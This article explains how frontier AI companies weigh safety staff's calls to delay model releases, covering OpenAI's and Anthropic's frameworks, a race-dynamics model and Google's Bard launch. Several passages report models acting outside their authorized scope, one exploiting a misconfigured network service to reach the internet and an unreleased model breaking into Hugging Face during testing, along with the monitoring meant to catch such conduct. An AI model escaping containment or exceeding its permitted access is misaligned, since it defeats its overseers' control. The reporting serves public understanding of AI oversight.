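# How frontier AI companies decide when their safety staff recommend delaying a model

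## How does an AI company decide whether a model is ready to release?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in OpenAI's tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls a model passes through between training and release and confirms that the company held this one back.

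Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train models at or near the highest level of capability. Before one of these companies releases a model to people outside the company, staff test whether the model could help someone do serious damage or do such damage on its own. The results go to whoever has authority over the launch. Safety staff sometimes advise waiting. Whether that advice is binding depends on the company's rules, most of which the companies wrote themselves.

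A company sets out its rules in a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will require at each level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists elements that the frameworks share. These include commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready, and some form of internal and external oversight. METR also cautions that each policy reflects its own approach to risk. The policies differ in important ways over who decides.

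A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. It placed a model at Critical for the first time on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. That model, GPT-6 Astra, was the predecessor of the one OpenAI shelved. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

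When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document reporting the safety tests and their results. Outsiders therefore see the results only after the company has decided to release the model, and a model that the company drops may never get a card.

"Delay" can mean several things. The mildest version is a few more weeks of testing. Safety staff might also accept a release but want it restricted, for example to customers whose identity the company has checked. A delay can also apply to a training run, long before there is a product. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's November account, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an incident on 20 September 2026, in which a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access. Or a delay can apply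 to internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff. This matters because, as IT之家 notes, OpenAI's employees can give an internal model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure before any customer uses it. The most extreme option is to drop the model.

These distinctions matter for judging any claim that a company "ignored" or "followed" its safety staff. A company can refuse a request for another month of testing and still restrict who gets the model. It can also postpone a launch while its own engineers keep using the model.

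### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets out who does what in deciding whether to release a model. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself). Staff who want to delay a launch over a different concern, such as a model that flatters lonely users, have to make their case through another channel.

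A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example if it could automate cyberattacks from end to end against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. The company needs suitable security controls while it develops a High model and adequate safeguards before it deploys one. A Critical model requires safeguards against severe harm during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

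OpenAI first checks a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, with automated tests it calls scalable evaluations. For each test, it sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. The testers try to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and equip it with the best software they have for the task. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding better ways to draw capabilities out of a model after its release.

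Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how readers interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework. The SAG can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is too thin to tell, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve human experts attacking the system, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so no score automatically decides the outcome, and the SAG can discount a good or bad result from a poor test.

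If our hypothetical model has reached High, OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways this launch could cause severe harm and matches each to a safeguard. It also gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, assesses the remaining risk and notes limitations in the information. For a model that is good at hacking, the safeguards against malicious users might include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, and giving the strongest version only to trusted customers. OpenAI separately considers the chance that the model itself misbehaves. Protections against this include requiring human approval of its actions and limiting what it can access.

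The SAG then assesses whether the safeguards are enough, taking into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. It has three possible findings:

1. It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, and recommends deployment.
2. It wants further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
3. It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends different conditions for the deployment or additional safeguards.

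None of the three is simply "do not release this model". A delay arises indirectly, from the time the company needs to run the extra evaluation or build the extra safeguard. If nobody can build the safeguard, the launch should in principle wait indefinitely, because OpenAI commits in the same document not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risk. But much depends on what counts as "sufficiently", which OpenAI does not quantify.

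The SAG's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the CEO or the CEO's designee. That person makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board, which sits above the CEO, can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI does not require board review before every launch.

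### Three provisions that limit the advisers

Three provisions of the framework matter most to the SAG's standing. The first, in an appendix on decision-making, concerns appointments. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair rotates and makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI says it wants both continuity of experience and fresh perspectives, and a panel of insiders has the practical advantage that the rest of the company will listen to them. Still, the leadership whose launches the group reviews also decides who sits on it next year. The framework contains no evidence that OpenAI has ever removed anyone for being too cautious, but a member who expects to object to launches several times a year may reasonably wonder about reappointment.

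OpenAI also allows leadership to decide without the SAG's participation, and states that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", a term for blocking a bill in the US Senate by refusing to let debate end. This is sensible in some cases. It prevents the SAG from blocking a launch without giving reasons, simply by never finishing its review, and it means an emergency decision to pull a model doesn't have to wait for a quorum. But the wording is much broader than those cases. It also lets leadership launch a model on Thursday when the SAG would like until the following month. The emergency argument is also weakened by a separate fast track in the same appendix, under which the SAG handles urgent reports quickly.

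In the remaining provision, which is in the main text of the framework, OpenAI writes that the SAG will strive to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks of severe harm". One can defend this as good engineering, because if a tighter filter removes the danger, there is no reason to withhold the whole product. But when safety staff object because they don't yet understand the model, asking for more time is a reasonable recommendation that is neither targeted nor non-disruptive. A reviewer following this instruction will feel some pressure to turn a general doubt into a request for a specific fix, which may leave the doubt unaddressed.

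Changes to the framework go through the same process as launches. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The CEO therefore has final say over both the framework and individual launches, subject to the board.

### Is version 2 still in force?

In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) dates the original framework to December 2023. Version 2 came sixteen months later. The company has since added related documents and announced a rewrite, so working out which rules apply takes some effort.

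OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets a lower bar for harm than the company's Preparedness Framework, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk. The company says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

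But the newer document changes little about who decides. OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance. The company keeps a written record of its reasons for finding a risk acceptable, and the SAG's recommendations inform that record "as available and appropriate". The SAG, the heads of the safety and preparedness teams, and the company's lawyers, compliance chief and executives can all propose changes to the framework, but the legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the framework needs. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

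Less than three months later, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework needed rebuilding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company no longer considered the framework a fit for the systems it was building. OpenAI changed its view because it appeared that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and because an unreleased model had, during testing, broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

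According to Constantin's report, OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed to the company underestimating what the model could do. The Preparedness Framework also depends on OpenAI's expectations. It applies to deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and to models still in development if OpenAI's forecasts justify including them. If the forecast is too low, the formal review may start too late or not at all, however much authority the reviewers have. OpenAI has since made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. The monitoring samples every token, the small units of text a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It requires roughly 20% extra computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls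 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicted that the pauses in training would lengthen release cycles for AI agents.

OpenAI does not seem to have finished updating its Preparedness Framework before it needed the update. In version 2, it said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, and that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. Yet in a post on 1 September, it still used the existing framework to classify Astra as Critical. OpenAI addressed the safeguards for that level in the same post, but a post about one model, written by a company that wants to release that model, is a weaker commitment than a general standard adopted beforehand.

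Later OpenAI documents place safety checks earlier in a model's development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that OpenAI should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said a framework to codify the practice was in progress. In its November account, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances. Those determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, under the oversight of the board's safety committee. According to IT之家's summary, the account also concedes that the safety-case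 process will slow releases.

Together, these documents suggest that version 2's division of roles still stands while the practice around it changes. Reviews at each stage are an improvement in one respect, because a concern that arises during training can surface months before the launch date. But "may be reviewed" does not require a review, and OpenAI has not announced any change that would give the SAG the final decision.

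### Who decides at the other companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Under that policy, the officer and the chief executive together determined whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. At OpenAI, by contrast, the SAG makes a recommendation but does not take part in the decision.

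Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company sets out the dangers of its models and its case for continuing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, describes a requirement, added in version 3.0, that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk (how much danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose). The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects members of the company's board. GovAI presents this approval as a commitment for special cases, so the ordinary decision presumably stays with management. Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and gives it approval over Anthropic's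 choice of reviewer.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives an idea of the information available to such a decision-maker. It covers the review that Anthropic conducts before it deploys a model internally. It also has a section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, which sets out its argument in eight numbered claims. Anthropic rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low and calls severe and pervasive unknown misalignment "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". I suspect most readers would find these candid judgments more informative than a pass mark. They also show why it matters who decides, because a company cannot determine from test results alone whether "somewhat likely" is good enough.

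The other three companies described their arrangements more briefly in frameworks they published in 2025, and they may have reassigned the roles since. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google DeepMind committed to making a model that had reached a threshold generally available only after an appropriate corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published the same month, gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set numerical criteria for deployment, including a dishonesty rate below one half on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. A numerical limit reduces the decision-maker's discretion, but how much depends on whoever sets the limit.

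| Company and text | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Its own staff, with outside evaluators for some models | Safety Advisory Group | CEO or a person the CEO designates | Board of directors |
| Anthropic (2025 roles, with 2026 additions) | Its own staff, with outside review of some Risk Reports | Staff who prepare the reports | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust must also approve a report that relies on marginal risk | Board, through its ordinary authority over management |
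| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Its own staff | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Not specified |
| Meta (February 2025) | Its own staff | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not specified |
| xAI (August 2025) | Its own staff | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

According to these texts, no company gives its safety staff a veto over releases that management cannot override. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest, because a joint decision needs the officer's agreement. Google DeepMind's approval requirement can block a release, but a corporate body grants the approval, not the people who ran the tests. OpenAI's safety staff have an advisory role.

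The SAG's advice can still influence a release. The group settles some questions itself, such as whether the framework covers an ambiguous case, and it approves the threat models that determine what the company tests for. OpenAI also commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, so overriding it should leave an internal record, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. OpenAI promises to publish its own reasoning for a major deployment, but it doesn't list the SAG's recommendation among the things it will disclose. If leadership overrules the group, outsiders will probably learn of it from the press or a former employee.

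## Why does competition push companies to release early?

A chief executive who receives a recommendation to delay has to weigh it against the business the company could lose by waiting. While the company holds back a finished model, its customers keep using the older one or try a rival's. The loss depends on what rivals launch in the meantime, which the company can only guess.

### What a delay costs

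Frontier AI companies usually hold the lead only briefly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines measures of language-model performance into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If a company with the best model delays its release by two months for more testing, a competitor may therefore have a better model by launch. However, the index measures capability, not sales, and few businesses rebuild their software each time the lead changes.

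The most detailed public figures on the money at stake come from Anthropic, which is preparing to go public. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* adds that most customers pay based on how much they use the models, and that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the nine months to September. Anthropic warns investors that large customers could reduce or stop their spending.

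On those figures, revenue averaged about $630 million a week. A delay would cost much less than that per week, because existing models would still bring in revenue. If holding back a new model for seven weeks cut Anthropic's revenue over that period by a tenth (a figure invented for illustration), the company would lose about $440 million. That is a lot for a safety team to ask the company to give up because the team feels uneasy about some test results.

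Anthropic could nevertheless easily afford to release one model late. The prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. The charge arose because notes that investors can convert into shares became more valuable as Anthropic did, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*. The operating loss was $693 million. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times as much. Anthropic could meet those commitments only with much higher revenue or a great deal more fundraising.

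The half-year and nine-month figures are probably unaudited, because US rules require an audit only of the annual accounts in a prospectus and companies normally present interim accounts without one. The 2025 results, with revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, are therefore more reliable than any figures for 2026. Mowshowitz's totals are his own summary of the filing.

A planned stock listing adds to the pressure. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, and the sale could raise $100 billion or more, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asianet Newsable. After the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event, some investors cut their valuation of it from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Saini and Wang of Reuters in *Anthropic opens books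 on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. When valuations can change that quickly, executives have a reason to avoid announcing that the next model is late. The new shareholders could not order a launch, because the founders would keep 50.1% of the votes, but they could sell their shares in response to a delay.

OpenAI is a partial counterexample. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public that year, citing AI safety. Saini and Wang also report that volatile markets had led other companies to postpone their listings, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to wait as well.

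Delaying a model's internal deployment can also set a company back against its rivals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If he is right, keeping a new model from Anthropic's own engineers also slows work on the next one. Under a plan like that, a pause requested by safety staff before internal use may hurt the company more than a late product launch would.

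The effect on staff morale is harder to measure. People who have worked on a model for months want to see it released, and many hold shares whose value depends on the company's success. They must find it frustrating to watch a rival release a worse model while theirs is still in testing. Other staff leave because they think the company is moving too fast, so a decision to release can also drive good people away.

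### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why even a company that is already ahead would cut back on safety. The paper was written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, long before today's companies were competing.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

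Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader picks a safety level s. The follower can then do one of two things:

- It can let the leader win. With probability s the leader succeeds and the follower gets 1 − e, so this is worth s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To make up the gap, it has to drop its own safety just below s − D. It then wins, and succeeds with a probability of almost s − D.

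The follower gains by undercutting the leader's safety level, s, if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than D/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader can set its safety as high as s = 0.3 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With e = 0.5, it can set s = 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In this second case, the follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth just under 0.3 to it. It gains nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety.

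Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula and assume that the leader settles at this ceiling. In their result, the leader always wins, but it takes less care than it would without a rival, because the follower would overtake it if it were more careful. If this carries over to real companies, a rival can make a leader less careful without releasing anything.

They also vary the number of teams and how much the teams know. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated with their formulas, for teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1.

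| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, including its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These figures, especially the zero, are not forecasts, but they show that adding teams makes the outcome worse in every row here. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

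Surprisingly, they also found that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut its precautions. AI companies now compare themselves on public leaderboards within days of a launch, which by this reasoning makes the race more dangerous. The result isn't an argument against companies publishing their safeguards, because their model covers information about capability, not about safeguards.

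### How well does the model fit AI companies?

The 2013 model's least realistic assumption is that there is one prize and one winner. A company that loses the top spot on Epoch's index can regain it a few months later, so losing one round should matter less than losing the whole race, and e should be lower. But if executives expect a system that can improve itself to make one company's lead permanent, they would mind losing a great deal, and the model would fit better than it does now.

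Armstrong and colleagues also assume that any safety measure slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion that covers the paper, a commenter objects that AI systems need some safety to work in the real world at all. That is true of preventing a coding assistant from deleting its user's files, since nobody would pay for one that did. It is much less true of a filter that stops one user in a million from getting help with a biological weapon. The other users gain nothing from that filter as customers, and it may occasionally block a biology student's legitimate question. The commenter also suggests adding a government regulator to the paper's model, which has none.

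In a 2019 paper on cooperation in AI development, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield worried that competition could lead companies to underinvest in safety. But safety is a collective action problem only if each company gains by skimping on it while all of them would be better off if nobody did. If customers, courts or regulators already make caution more profitable than carelessness, a company has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do, even without an agreement. Whether competition weakens a safeguard therefore depends on which safeguard it is and who bears the consequences if it is missing.

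The model also assumes that each team knows its own s, the probability that its system is safe. In practice, safety staff who want a delay and executives who want a launch often disagree about that number. An executive who thinks s is 0.99 when it is really 0.9 will accept ten times as much risk as intended, even without enmity towards anyone.

Companies that wish each other well can still race if each thinks the other is careless, as a small extension of the model (not in the paper) shows. Suppose the follower has no enmity but believes that the leader's precautions are only half as good as they look. Letting the leader win is then worth only s/2 to the follower, so it gains by undercutting whenever s − D is greater than s/2. This gives the same ceiling on safety as an enmity of 0.5, so a lead of 0.3 again allows a safety level of up to 0.6.

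### How competition entered the safety frameworks

Companies have written some of this reasoning into their rules. OpenAI did so in section 4.3 of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, under the heading "Marginal risk". The section applies if another developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions:

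1. It assesses that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Under these conditions, OpenAI could not invoke the section simply because a rival was about to launch something popular, and it could not lower its safeguards quietly. The third condition, which OpenAI says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, also prevents it from becoming the least careful developer.

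The least careful developer can still determine how far the others may lower their protections. If five companies adopted the same clause and a sixth released a dangerous model with hardly any protection, all five could reduce their own protections to just above the sixth's level. The first condition is meant to stop this where it would do harm, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The condition also gets easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous, because each model adds less to a risk that is already high.

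Google DeepMind and Meta both took rivals into account in their February 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it did not list conditions as OpenAI did. Meta based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome, so a model that only matched what was already available could stay below the threshold.

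### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made the largest change of this kind on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version removed a commitment, made in earlier versions, to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people believed. According to GovAI, the original 2023 policy had an escape clause, but only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the clause in the second version, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones, while pressing the US government to act.

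An appendix to the current version, 3.4, sets out when competition will and won't lead Anthropic to delay. Its first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable only if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research is dramatically accelerating AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
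|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
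| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind and have weaker safeguards | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the appendix does not cover |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts its precautions most in the last situation, because D is small. That situation also resembles the present. The median stay at the top is about seven weeks, so a company will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up.

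If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on rivals' behaviour to justify continuing, it must publish a comparison with those rivals, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

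Anthropic's main argument for the change is that one company's restraint does not make the world safe. It says that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if "competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators getting involved.

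The other reasons are more practical. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said that it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but few people are persuaded by such unclear evidence. It also judged that it might not be able to build some of the stricter safeguards alone. For the strictest, it cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the security needed to keep out the most capable state hackers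 as "currently not possible".

GovAI gives a further reason, which I find the most convincing. If reaching a threshold means expensive safeguards or even a pause, the company has an incentive to decide that its model hasn't reached it. A strict rule can therefore bias the measurement it relies on. This is a problem for anyone who wants binding rules, including the critics of the new policy, unless someone outside the company does the measuring.

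Some of those critics object mainly to the broken promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change on LessWrong, concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. A commenter replies that Anthropic employees explicitly said it had, on more than a dozen occasions, and told the commenter to hold the company to it. This is one person's account of private conversations with unnamed staff. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that walking back a promise harms a company even if it had a strong reason, and even if the promise was never a hard commitment. That harm matters here because a voluntary safety policy depends almost entirely on the company's word.

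GovAI worries more about the consequences. If a company reports that a model's risk is unacceptably high and deploys it anyway, it will not face the same scrutiny from the public, and perhaps regulators, as it would have for breaking an explicit pledge. Other companies may cite the change to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. GovAI also thinks that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation, and that it could have made promises of its own that required little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

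Even so, GovAI's researchers became more positive about the new policy. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a pledge it would abandon when the time came, and they noted that it had not lowered any existing protection. This is a reasonable defence of the policy as a description of how Anthropic will behave. It is less reassuring to a safety researcher at the company who wants to delay a model and who, until February, could point to a written commitment to pause.

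### The case for keeping up

Companies also have reasons to release early that are unrelated to sales. One is that they may learn more about safety by releasing models gradually. Millions of users will find failures that a few hundred testers miss, and society has more time to adapt if models improve in small steps than if a company holds back for a year and then releases everything at once.

This argument is strong for ordinary failures but much weaker for the harms that the frameworks cover. OpenAI tracks a capability under its Preparedness Framework only if the resulting harm would be immediate or could not be remedied. A company can't learn by trial and error from such harms. The argument also supports starting with a small group of trusted users at least as well as it supports a launch to everyone.

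The argument for influence is closer to the reasons Anthropic gives. A careful company with a mediocre model has few customers, little money for research and little influence in Washington. If it keeps its models close to the most capable ones, it can do safety research on them and set an example that others feel pressure to follow. Anthropic says its original policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since done so, and says these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

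Anthropic did influence OpenAI, but the dates weaken the argument for being first. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index throughout that period and until February 2024, so Anthropic had its clearest success at changing a rival's behaviour while it was behind that rival. It presumably had to be a serious competitor for anyone to care, but it doesn't seem to have needed the best model. This suggests that a careful company could occasionally delay a release by seven weeks without losing its influence.

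Every company can also make this argument about itself. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that its staff understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly", according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). This is the mutual distrust in the extended model above, where two teams race without ill will. If the people at each company think theirs is the careful one, most of them are wrong, and all have a reason to hurry. Saini and Wang report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI community to slow the release of new capabilities, and that the company then launched Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI's Astra. He may have been sincere both times. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

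Finally, a company has a selfish reason to listen to its safety staff, because haste can lose it time and money. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face breach, and for another 11 days after the incident on 20 September. Those 25 days are about half the median stay at the top of Epoch's index. Better containment beforehand might have taken less time. A serious accident could also bring lawsuits and drive away large customers, which matters to a company that gets a quarter of its revenue from five of them.

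But a company can't judge how careful to be from its own losses alone. It can't lose more than it is worth, and most of the severe harm that OpenAI's framework covers would fall on people who never bought anything from the company. Fear of lawsuits should therefore prevent some careless launches, especially those likely to hurt paying customers, but it should do much less to prevent launches that carry a small chance of an enormous disaster.

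## What happened when companies went ahead despite safety concerns?

Accounts of launches that went ahead despite safety concerns usually come from employees who talked to reporters or from watchdog groups that compared a launch with the company's published rules. In one unusual case, OpenAI published a post-mortem of its own bad decision.

These cases can help show how a concern fails to stop a launch, but they cannot show how often companies overrule their safety staff, because staff have little reason to tell a journalist about a delay they were granted. Suppose a company's safety staff asked for 20 delays and got 16, and someone told the press about two of the four refusals. Readers would know of two requests, both refused, although the company had agreed to four out of five.

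### Bard: a manager overrules her team

Google released Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, in March 2023, after employees had seen it give inaccurate and sometimes dangerous answers, including scuba-diving advice that would "likely result in serious injury or death". Bloomberg first reported this, drawing on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former employees, according to TweakTown's *Google was warned against launching 'cringeworthy' Bard AI, report claims*. In February, one employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." About 7,000 colleagues saw the message, according to PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot*. Members of Google's AI governance team also submitted a formal risk evaluation concluding that Bard could cause harm and was not ready.

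ChatGPT had been out for less than four months, and Google was treating it as a "code red". Digital Trends, citing the Bloomberg report, says Google had ordered its AI ethics staff not to obstruct any generative AI product it was building. Those orders probably did more damage than the decision on Bard, because they also applied to every later product.

It is less clear who made the decision. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled her own team's evaluation in March. Gennai replied that the decision was not solely hers and that senior leaders from other groups took part, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*. If she is right, the other executives who approved the launch were further from the evaluation than she was. In both accounts, Google went ahead with the launch against the written conclusion of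 the team that assessed the risk.

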